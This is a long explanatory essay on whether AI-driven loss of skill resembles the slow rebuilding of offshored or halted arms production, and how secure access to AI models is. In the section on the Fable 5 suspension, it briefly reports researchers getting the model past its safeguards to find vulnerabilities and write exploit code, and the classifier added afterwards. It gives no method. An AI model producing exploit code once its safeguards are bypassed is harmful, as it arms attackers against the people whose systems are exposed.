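# Offshored factories and skills lost to AI: where the comparison holds and where it fails

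## What is the comparison between offshored factories and skills lost to AI?

Offshoring means moving production to another country, usually to cut costs, and reshoring means bringing it back. Governments and companies often find reshoring slow and expensive, partly because a factory depends on its workers' tacit knowledge as well as its buildings and machines. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. Giving it to a new workforce requires either training them beside people who still do the work or attempting codification, which means putting the know-how into a form, such as a manual or a program, that others can use without the original workers' help.

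Some writers now expect the same trouble when people hand skilled work to artificial intelligence. If an AI system writes a company's software for ten years, the company's programmers may lose their skill through disuse, which is called deskilling. Younger people may never acquire the skill, because AI already does the simple jobs on which beginners used to learn. This second loss, skill never formed, is arguably worse, because a programmer who is out of practice has some skill to recover.

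The clearest recent statement of the comparison is *The West Forgot How to Build. Now It's Forgetting Code*, a 2026 essay on the site techtrenches.dev. Its author runs software teams in Ukraine and saw how the West's arms shortage affected the country. The essayist argues that an industry builds up a capability over decades, then finds a cheaper substitute and stops training newcomers. The industry saves money until a crisis requires the old capability, which then takes years to rebuild. The essayist identifies the substitute as the peace dividend in defence (the money governments saved on arms after the Cold War) and AI in software.

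### Missiles, shells and gunpowder

Most of the essay's evidence comes from the years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when Western governments found that they could not quickly replace the weapons they were giving away. One was the Stinger, a heat-seeking missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder at aircraft. By June 2023 the United States had sent Ukraine nearly 2,000 of them, according to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023). The US Army had ordered 1,700 replacements in May 2022, for delivery in 2026, though GovCon Wire's *Raytheon Secures $624M Contract to Restock Army Stinger Missiles; Wes Kremer Quoted* (2022) puts the order at 1,300.

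Wes Kremer, the president of Raytheon, which makes the missile, told Defense One that it would take about 30 months before Stingers started coming off the line, largely because the company had to set up the factory and train its staff. Raytheon had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach, and its blueprints dated from the Carter administration. The essay repeats all this correctly, but it gives only one cause for the four-year wait, which is that the people who knew how to build the missile had retired and nobody had replaced them.

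Raytheon's executives named other causes. Greg Hayes, the chief executive of its parent company, told analysts in April 2022 that some components were no longer on sale, as Selinger reported in *Increasing Stinger missile production will take time, Raytheon CEO says*. A year later Hayes said that engineers were redesigning circuit cards. Experienced workers would have had to wait for the same parts. Workers also still had to fit the nose cone by hand, because automating the job would have meant redesigning the seeker and certifying the weapon again.

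Production had not quite stopped, either. L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne’s Stinger Propulsion Contract will Support Raytheon’s Replenishment* (2024) reports that the supplier had kept making Stinger motors at its Arkansas plant, about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors, for foreign buyers and to extend the life of American stocks. Only the production of new missiles for US forces had lapsed, for nearly 20 years. The Stinger is therefore weaker evidence of lost know-how than the essay suggests, but it is fairly good evidence that a production line can be slow to speed up even when parts of it are still running. In July 2026, Raytheon (2026) announced a plan to double output, with a German company building the guidance section and final assembly taking place in the Netherlands.

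Artillery shells are produced in larger quantities and have a better official record. The US Army planned to raise output of the 155 mm shell, a NATO-standard howitzer round, from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025, but in March 2026 it had reached 36,000. These figures come from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the evaluation at length. Output was still 36,000 a month in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. The essayist is therefore right that American output had not reached half its target.

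The reasons fit the essay less well. The Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, that was supposed to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. By March 2026 it had made none that met the contract. The contractor, a division of General Dynamics, had 20 years' experience making such parts in Scranton, Pennsylvania. It bought machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the longer and heavier M795. The Army accepted the risk because the machinery was available and adapting it looked faster than buying new machinery.

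Mesquite accounts for less than half of the gap. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that Scranton was making 15,000 shell bodies a month against a planned 35,000, after trouble upgrading its equipment, and that a Canadian plant was making about 10,000 against 15,000. Only the plant in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, was on schedule. Lost skills may have contributed to these problems, but outsiders cannot tell because the inspector general redacted the specific technical problems at Mesquite. The cause on record, however, is an unproven process that an experienced firm proposed to save time.

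Europe also had a shortfall. According to the techtrenches.dev essay, the European Union promised Ukraine in March 2023 that it would deliver a million shells within twelve months, but it delivered about half by the deadline and reached the million in December 2024. France made 30,000 shells of 155 mm calibre in 2022, now makes 60,000 a year and plans to make 150,000 in 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The only French company able to make the hollow shell bodies went into receivership in October 2026. France could lose the company's skill for lack of money, even though that skill was still in use in France and in great demand.

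A shell also needs propellant, the powder that drives it out of the gun, and France did offshore its production. The manufacturer Eurenco stopped making powder in France in 2007 and left it to affiliates in Sweden and Germany, according to Reuters' *Ukraine war leads France to restore gunpowder production* (2025). About half of the 135 employees at its Bergerac site had worked on powder, according to *Bergerac powder plant*, from the French broadcasting archive INA. After the invasion of Ukraine, Eurenco built new infrastructure at Bergerac in less than a year for €100 million, half of it from an EU programme. It planned to make 1,200 tonnes of powder a year at first and 1,800 later.

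The essay dates the French restart to 2024 and stresses that it came seventeen years after the shutdown. The date looks early. According to a report by Industrie Online from early 2025, the first line had been tested only with inert materials, it was still waiting for its explosives permit, and some 80 of 250 staff had yet to be recruited and trained. More importantly, seventeen years is how long France went without a powder plant, not how long it takes to rebuild one. For most of that time nobody was trying, and construction went quickly once somebody did. Eurenco's affiliates had kept making powder, so the company could presumably draw on people who still knew how, and Eurenco speaks of relocating both production and know-how to France.

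The essayist overstates the case in concluding from examples like these that money "was never the constraint. Knowledge was." Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, gives a more ordinary explanation in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026): after the Cold War the United States expected short regional wars, saw no need for large stocks and sized its arms industry for efficient peacetime output. The most advanced missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, and CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* traces the difficulty to designs and budgets that never aimed at large-scale production. In November 2026, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon still had no overarching plan linking production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).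 Raytheon was plainly short of know-how, but the shell plants were mostly short of working machinery.

### Production that stopped at home

Several of these cases involve no offshoring. The Pentagon stopped buying the Army's Stingers, and the United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, in 1989 and then struggled to make it again. Making these products at home was not enough to preserve the skills, because people keep a skill by practising it, and they practise when somebody orders the product. In the French case, the work went abroad and the know-how apparently survived there.

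A country that builds its own data centres and trains its own models controls its supply of AI, but its programmers may still lose their skill.

The AI case is also worse in one respect, because offshoring leaves the skill with workers abroad. Swedish and German workers could make powder while French workers could not, and a buyer in trouble can hire such workers or learn from them. If AI systems take over a kind of work everywhere at once, there may be no foreign workforce to learn from.

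### From missiles to software

Because arms production took years to recover, the essayist infers that software skill would too. By the essayist's count, increasing arms production took three to five years for simple systems and five to ten for complex ones. A software developer needs three to five years to become competent and ten or more to reach the top grades, and neither money nor AI can shorten this. If companies stop hiring beginners now, the senior engineers of the 2030s will not exist.

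The essay cites four signs that this has begun. Salesforce said it would hire no more software engineers in 2025. In one survey, 54% of engineering leaders expected AI assistants to reduce junior hiring in the long term, and in another, 62% of university computing departments reported falling enrolment. The author's last hiring round drew 2,253 candidates and ended in four hires. This evidence is only suggestive, since the first survey records what managers expect and the four hires may reflect an unusually high bar.

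The two sets of years also measure different things. The time needed to ramp up munitions production includes pouring concrete, buying presses, replacing obsolete parts and getting permits. The ten years for a developer are the time a beginner takes to become an expert. Both happen to fall between three and ten years, but the munitions figure doesn't support the software one. The weapons cases support a more modest claim, that institutions readily let go of things they cannot get back quickly. Estimating how quickly software skill could come back requires evidence about how people learn to program.

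### Four premises

Without its examples, the argument needs four premises:

1. The supply can fail.
2. The know-how is hard to write down.
3. When the supply fails, people need the skill themselves.
4. Rebuilding the skill is slow.

A rough formula combines these factors. For a skill that nobody has kept up, the expected loss is *p* × *h* × min(*D*, *T*) × *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the supply fails, and *h* is the chance that people must then do the work themselves. *D* is how long the failure lasts. *T* is the relearning time, from the start of rebuilding until people can do the work acceptably without the machine, and *c* is the loss from each month without the work. The formula uses the minimum because the loss ends when the machine comes back or people have relearned, whichever happens first. The difficulty of writing know-how down has no separate term because it affects *T*, since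 a good manual shortens relearning. Held skill, meaning skill that people still have when the failure begins, brings *T* close to zero.

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other, and it often changes only one of these quantities. If a hospital runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own machines, no foreign government can cut off its access, so *p* falls for that kind of failure. But the model may still give wrong answers, and the doctors would take just as long to relearn what they had forgotten. If a programmer's know-how is easier to write down than a forge worker's, *T* shrinks. That makes no difference in a one-afternoon outage, because *D* was already the smaller number, but it could matter a great deal in a failure that lasts three years. A single disanalogy defeats the whole argument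 only if it brings some factor near zero in every kind of failure worth worrying about.

The factory comparison helps least with the premise that people must step in. An army that runs out of shells needs a shell factory and people who can run it, but a user who loses one AI model may be able to switch to another. The essayist concedes a similar point, that AI may be good enough in five years for the loss of skill not to matter.

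### AI as an offshore contractor

A rival comparison also uses offshoring but leaves out the crisis. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, a software developer's blog post, likens AI to the programming shops in India, Vietnam and Bangladesh to which Western companies sent work in the 2000s. The companies saved money, but the code sometimes looked right and then broke in use. Those that got good results wrote detailed specifications, divided the work into pieces they could review, and read the code they got back. The blogger recommends the same practices for AI, and argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to understanding the problem, splitting it up and checking the result.

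On this picture, people need their skill every working day, even when the supply of AI is uninterrupted, so secure access to AI does not settle the question. This is also the more hopeful comparison, because people who specify and check are still practising something, though it is less clear whether they practise enough. The blogger points out that programmers used to come to understand a problem by writing the code, and now they must do that work separately. The techtrenches.dev essay also reports that review has become the bottleneck, and the essayist has responded by adding reviewers and requiring a written explanation of every change. The team documents everything as well. The essayist writes that the documentation works because the people reading it have the expertise to act on it, and admits to not knowing what happens when they no longer do.

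## Is access to AI more secure than access to a foreign factory?

The comparison with factories assumes a supply that can fail, and AI looks much harder to cut off than a foreign plant. An American company can use models that run in American data centres. Several firms sell models of similar ability, so a customer who loses access to one can often switch to another within minutes. A model is also a file, and anyone who holds a copy can duplicate it or load it years later with its abilities unchanged. Nobody can copy or store a workforce this way, which is why Raytheon had to call its retired Stinger builders back to teach. In the formula for the expected loss, these advantages lower *p*, the chance that the supply fails. They also shorten *D*, the length of the failure, which ends for the customer once a substitute is running.

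Calling AI "at hand" in this way involves four claims: that the hardware is in the right country, that no outsider may lawfully switch it off, that substitutes exist, and that the user can keep a working copy. For a powder plant, the first two mostly go together, since the French state has authority over a plant in Bergerac. With AI, the first can be true without the second, because the user, the data centre and the company that owns the model may be in three different countries.

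### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

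The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and replied that weaker models, including other companies' models, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's side is harder to judge because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

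Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that access began to return on 1 July. The suspension had lasted about 18 days, which Bove (2026) rounded to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* and a DW report rounded to about three weeks.

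Americans using an American model on American soil lost access along with everyone else, so the location of the hardware gave them no protection. Buying Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services didn't help either, because Anthropic had to restore access there too. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns companies to search their software for hidden dependence, since internal tools and customer services may send requests to a model without anyone logging in. A company whose systems automatically adopt the newest model could have relied on Fable 5 without deciding to.

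Nationality did affect who got access back first. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its remaining partners, including the foreign ones.

The loss was sudden but limited, because all of Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8. A customer could switch to a somewhat weaker model the same evening. Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's account, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Opus 4.8 answers those instead.

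A wider order would have been harder to get around. DW reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A European firm that paid both companies, keeping one as a backup, would still have depended on one government. The number of suppliers overstates a firm's security when a single decision can stop several of them.

### OpenAI and Cursor

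A provider can also withdraw by choice. In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but would supply no new models during that period.

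The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to give Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, and that neither company disclosed the price. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, but nobody has confirmed them.

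Cursor's users therefore kept the models they had and apparently went about three months without new ones inside the tool. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that even under the original plan, developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys, the credentials customers use to buy directly from OpenAI. IDC also saw a commercial side to the decision, since OpenAI sells a competing programming tool called Codex. A tool that offers five companies' models may depend on suppliers that would rather sell directly to its customers.

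Contractual notice protects a customer only while another model is available. Seventy-six days is plenty of time to change models, but it would be little help to a company that had to replace AI with people, because developers take years to train.

### Microsoft's licences and the cost of access

Sometimes the customer ends the access. Microsoft gave thousands of employees Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in December 2025, and about six months later The Verge reported that it was cancelling most of the licences. The decision applied to the division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams, which was to stop using Claude Code by late June, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back*. In a memo, an executive described the change as a consolidation around GitHub Copilot CLI, which Microsoft owns and can adapt to its own code. Unnamed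 sources said money was also a factor, because Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June. Hindustan Times later gave the cost of computing as the reason, without naming a source. Cost was probably one reason, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

The developers lost a tool that many preferred, but they could still use Claude models through Copilot CLI. The move away from Claude seems to have continued. Kanchwala, in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, relays a report that Microsoft cut its planned spending of $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology by a third, and that the number of Claude Code users at Meta fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. Both companies were directing staff to their own AI tools.

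Microsoft had also limited its employees' use of Fable 5 by 11 June, the day before the government's order. It was concerned that Anthropic keeps customers' data for at least 30 days (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). Anthropic introduced this retention rule to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

Price may become a more common obstacle to using AI than any government. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026). The research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by nearly 90% between 2025 and 2030, but it doesn't expect companies' bills to fall with it. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens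 than chatbots. A company that could no longer afford AI would need its employees' old skills when it had little money to retrain them.

### Keeping a copy

Being able to store a model helps only those who hold the file. Only the developer holds the file for a closed model, so customers must accept the developer's timetable. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that two older models, GPT-5 and o3, would stop accepting requests through its standard API on 11 December. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop the same day, as TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains. Customers can switch to more capable replacements, but they have to test their software again, and some will pay more. The recommended substitute for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text.

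The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall a copy that somebody has already downloaded, but the licence may restrict how that copy is used. RedMonk (2026) reserves "fully open" for models under a recognised open-source licence and uses "open weight" for those with some restrictions on use, such as Meta's Llama. A company planning to rely on a copy should therefore read the licence first.

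Switching to an open-weight model would mean giving up some ability, though not a great deal. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines results from many tests, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in more recent comparisons, with about seven months on a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber skills in October. These comparisons cover particular skills, so they don't show that the general gap has widened since May.

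For everyday work, the difference may be even smaller. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. A company that had to fall back on such a model would have roughly the AI it had six months earlier.

The machines needed to run the models are a bigger difficulty. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to Tunguz, a technology investor. Even compressed to four bits (half a byte) each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. If an accelerator, the kind of chip that does a model's arithmetic, has 192 gigabytes, a server with eight of them has about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves little room for the text the model is working on. One copy would realistically need two such servers,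 and a company with thousands of users would need many more.

Smaller models are much easier to keep. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes at the same compression. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a version of Qwen 3.8 of that size on his laptop in November. It is presumably much less capable than the larger version, but a small office could keep it ready without buying a server.

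A large model also needs staff to install the software that runs it, keep that software secure, connect it to the company's other systems, and check that the model can do the company's work. If one person must always be on duty, that is 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays. A medical practice, unlike a bank, usually can't afford this. It could instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. The practice wouldn't have its own copy, but it could change hosts and keep the same model.

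All this has to be in place beforehand. A company that has saved the file but owns no suitable machines must buy or rent them during the crisis, when other companies are probably trying to do the same. It also needs people who still know how to run servers, a skill that companies are now handing to AI.

### Countries that own their AI and countries that rent it

The argument that access to AI is secure applies best to the United States and China, because both have leading developers, large data centres and legal power over them. The Fable 5 affair showed that Washington could stop the use of an American model worldwide and then permit it again. A European government could do neither. A data centre in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

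Even in the United States, a company's access to AI may be insecure when the country's access is secure. In June, American businesses lost the use of Fable 5, although the government never lost control of it.

Countries without a leading developer are better off than countries without a powder plant, because they can download models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which gives a European company a fallback that Washington doesn't control. Beijing can't recall copies that have already been downloaded, though it could discourage developers from publishing the next version. France's Mistral also publishes some open-weight models. Reflection AI, an American start-up that intends to build more, told Dataconomy that nations and companies increasingly recognise the risk of depending only on closed models. The company has an interest in saying so, but the events of June support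 the claim.

No country is independent in chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading accelerators, but TSMC manufactures them. TSMC now has a factory in Arizona, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan. Much of the fast memory the accelerators need comes from South Korea, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is in a weaker position because the United States restricts what it may buy, and The Standard reported in December 2026 on a further push in Congress to curb its access to Nvidia's chips. The factory argument applies directly to chips, because the United States sent a difficult kind of manufacturing abroad and bringing it back is slow.

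An interruption in the supply of chips would take longer to cause harm than a shortage of shells, which an army uses up soon after production stops. Data centres can keep running their existing chips for years, though a small share will fail. At first, providers would be unable to add capacity for new customers or larger models, and prices would probably rise.

Competing developers may also rent computing power from the same company. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month and Google pays it $920 million, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. Reflection AI has agreed to pay $150 million a month until May 2029. If a customer keeps Google's models in reserve in case Claude fails, trouble at SpaceX could affect both. The effect would probably be partial, since Anthropic has also committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

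### Five failures and three firms

The table below compares how three firms would fare in five kinds of failure. One American and one European firm rent closed models from American providers, and the third firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The entries are inferred from the cases above, which include no 2026 precedent for the last two rows.

| Failure | US firm that rents | European firm that rents | Firm with its own open-weight copy |
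|---|---|---|---|
| One provider is down | Switches to another, quickly if it has prepared | The same | Keeps working |
| A provider withdraws | Switches during the notice period; may pay more and lose fine-tuned versions | The same | Keeps its copy, but may get no newer version |
| The US government restricts a model | May lose the model at once; could be among the first to get it back | May lose several American models together; depends on a foreign government to restore them | Keeps its copy unless its own government forbids the use |
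| The supply of chips stops | Keeps its service at first; later faces higher prices or rationing | The same, perhaps behind American customers | Runs until its machines wear out; cannot easily replace them |
| Power fails for a long time | Can use a data centre elsewhere if its own office has power and a connection | The same | Stops unless it has a generator and fuel |

The firm with its own copy does best in the first three rows, but it takes on a risk that the others leave to their providers. If its server room floods, it has no AI until it repairs the machines or rents others. Keeping a rented model in reserve would cover most of that risk, since the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

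Most firms could get through the first two failures by switching to another model, without anyone relearning a skill. In an outage, they would need human skill mainly in the minutes or hours before the switch. A government order is more dangerous for the European firm, especially if it covers every American provider and the firm has no copy of a model. The firm would then need its people's skills immediately. It could download an open-weight model the next day, but it might wait weeks for the machines to run a large one.

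A stop in chip supply could last for years, which is long enough for relearning to matter. Existing data centres would keep running, so companies would have warning. They could decide which work to return to people, and staff could practise while AI was still available to help them.

A long power failure comes with no such warning, but human skill is also less of a substitute when the power is out. A programmer can't write software without electricity, with or without AI, though a doctor can still examine a patient. A firm with its own copy of the model could run it on a generator, since an eight-accelerator server draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, plus power for cooling. The firm would also have to power its staff's computers and keep finding fuel.

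## Is knowledge work easier to write down than factory work?

How soon people could take work back from AI depends partly on what their predecessors wrote down. A factory's drawings leave out much of what its workers do with their hands. Knowledge work consists largely of text and numbers, so a newcomer might be able to learn it from the files. If so, the factory comparison overstates how long relearning would take.

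### What can people write down?

Michael Polanyi started the modern discussion of tacit knowledge with the remark that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to explain how. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, repeats Polanyi's example of a carpenter who watches the nail while a half-noticed feel for the hammer guides his hand. Polanyi thought that written knowledge depends on the same kind of awareness, since a formula or a map means nothing to a reader who brings no knowledge to it. Kimble also reports Paul Duguid's related argument that if a document needs a codebook to explain it, the codebook needs explaining too, and so on without end, so anyone who writes a manual has to assume that the reader already knows something.

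In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed physics laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from designs in journals. None of them managed it from the papers alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had a working laser, and even that was sometimes not enough. The physicists couldn't tell whether they had the skill until they switched the laser on. Collins later pointed out that a visitor can pick up a habit in another laboratory without the visitor or the host realising that the experiment depends on it.

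Economists have been more skeptical of the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) complained that the term "now obscures more than it clarifies" (quoted in Kimble). They argued that much so-called tacit knowledge is merely uncodified, because writing it down costs more than it would bring in. Ten people who share an office have little reason to write a manual for each other. They may also have learned an old manual so well that nobody opens it, and a visitor would mistake what they do for a skill that was never written down.

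The economists' view implies that a company can prevent most of the loss by paying to have knowledge written down, while Polanyi's implies that some will be lost whatever the company pays. The laser example is consistent with both views, since a physicist could have written down the missing details after learning that they mattered. But companies have to pay for this work while their experts are still there, when a written record seems least necessary.

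A company that hopes to relearn a job from its records should therefore check that the records exist, that a beginner can use them, and that someone will keep them up to date once machines do the work.

### Fogbank

Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States stopped making in 1989, is an example of factory work that was hard to restart. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make it again for a warhead called the W76. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The only part of the production line left was a small pilot plant.

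The agency objected to this account. In a reply that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denies that it ever lost the recipe but concedes that the retirements made the job harder. Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own version in 2009, summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records and followed it in a modern plant, and the product came out purer than the original. But the warhead needed an impurity that the new purification method removed. The old method had left some of it behind, and a later step relied on it. The original workers hadn't known this and so hadn't recorded it, which means the agency may well have had the recipe, but in an incomplete form.

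The techtrenches.dev essayist first wrote that the original workers knew about the impurity. After a reader's correction, the essayist argued that the workers' ignorance strengthens the case about lost knowledge. It does strengthen the case against relying on documents, but it also means the retired workers could not have told anyone what was wrong. If the old plant had stayed open, they could have kept making good Fogbank without understanding it, at least until somebody improved the cleaning.

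The rebuilding gave the agency a better record of the process than the original workers had. The new team measured how much of the impurity the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

The essayist also mentions $69 million in cost overruns, but only part of that went on relearning. GAO attributes $22 million to the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. GAO mostly blames management. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the agency had moved money away from the pilot plant. The agency had also dropped the substitute early on because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before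 so we can do it again" is often wrong.

The agency had allowed two years to perfect the process. The plant opened around March 2006 and, by the agency's account, had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008. Earlier work at the pilot plant gave some help. Relearning therefore took about two years after the plant opened, much less than the eight years between the decision and the first refurbished warhead.

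### Tax rules and tax judgement

Tax accounting has far better records than Fogbank had. Legislatures publish the law, tax authorities publish guidance with worked examples, and courts publish the reasons for their decisions. They would have to keep publishing even if software prepared every return, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires, whereas nobody had a comparable reason to keep Fogbank's records in order.

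A beginner would still struggle to use these public rules. Suppose a landlord replaces part of a roof. Under American tax rules, the landlord can deduct a repair at once but must spread the cost of an improvement over many years. The regulations define both, with examples, but somebody still has to decide whether this work is a repair or an improvement. Accountants learn to do that by handling many such cases. Accountants at one Finnish firm lost part of their skill after years of leaving the work to software, even though the rules were public. American auditing standards also assume an experienced reader, since they require an auditor's working papers to make sense to an experienced auditor who had no part in the job.

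Public rules also contain nothing about a particular client. A company may value its stock in an odd way because of an agreement its accountant reached with the tax office ten years ago. A new accountant can look up the general rule in an afternoon, but will find the agreement only if somebody recorded it in the client's file.

### Programs and the reasons for them

A computer program seems better documented than any tax return, because its code specifies exactly what the computer will do. A programmer who has the code has the product itself, not just a description of it like Raytheon's missile blueprints.

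The best-known argument that this isn't enough comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, programmers who have the theory know how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, why each part is as it is, and how to meet a new demand without spoiling the design. He held that no documentation fully contains this knowledge.

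A payroll program might hold every payment above a certain amount for two days. A programmer can see the rule in the code, but the code may not show why it is there. The bank may have required the delay, somebody may have added it after a fraud, or it may have been a guess. A programmer asked to speed up payments needs to know which.

Naur based his argument on two cases. In the first, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Several times they still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, because they overlooked facilities that the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly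 and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers worked on the compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. They couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, but kept running into problems that the first group cleared up easily.

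Both anecdotes come from one man's experience and contacts, and neither compares a team that had good documents with a similar team that lacked them. The compiler story is still hard for Cowan and colleagues to explain, because someone had already borne the cost of writing the documents. The second group was motivated, but its members could not see which parts of the documents applied to their problem. Naur's explanation was that a programmer must recognise when a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that nobody can reduce this sense of similarity to rules, just as nobody can for faces or tunes.

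In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, so its owners find out only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

Programs also contain accidental dependencies, but software is much easier to experiment on than Fogbank was. Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, told the story of the game SimCity, which kept using pieces of memory after it had given them up. This happened to work on the older system, DOS, but not on the new version of Windows. Without the game's authors or their notes, Microsoft's programmers took the code apart, stepped through it until they found the fault, and made Windows treat SimCity as a special case. The Fogbank team worked with a flammable solvent, could make only small test batches in the pilot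 plant until the new plant opened, and could not explode a warhead to check the result.

Programmers can work out most of what a program does by running it and changing it, but not why it includes a two-day delay if the reason was a telephone call from the bank.

### Comprehension debt

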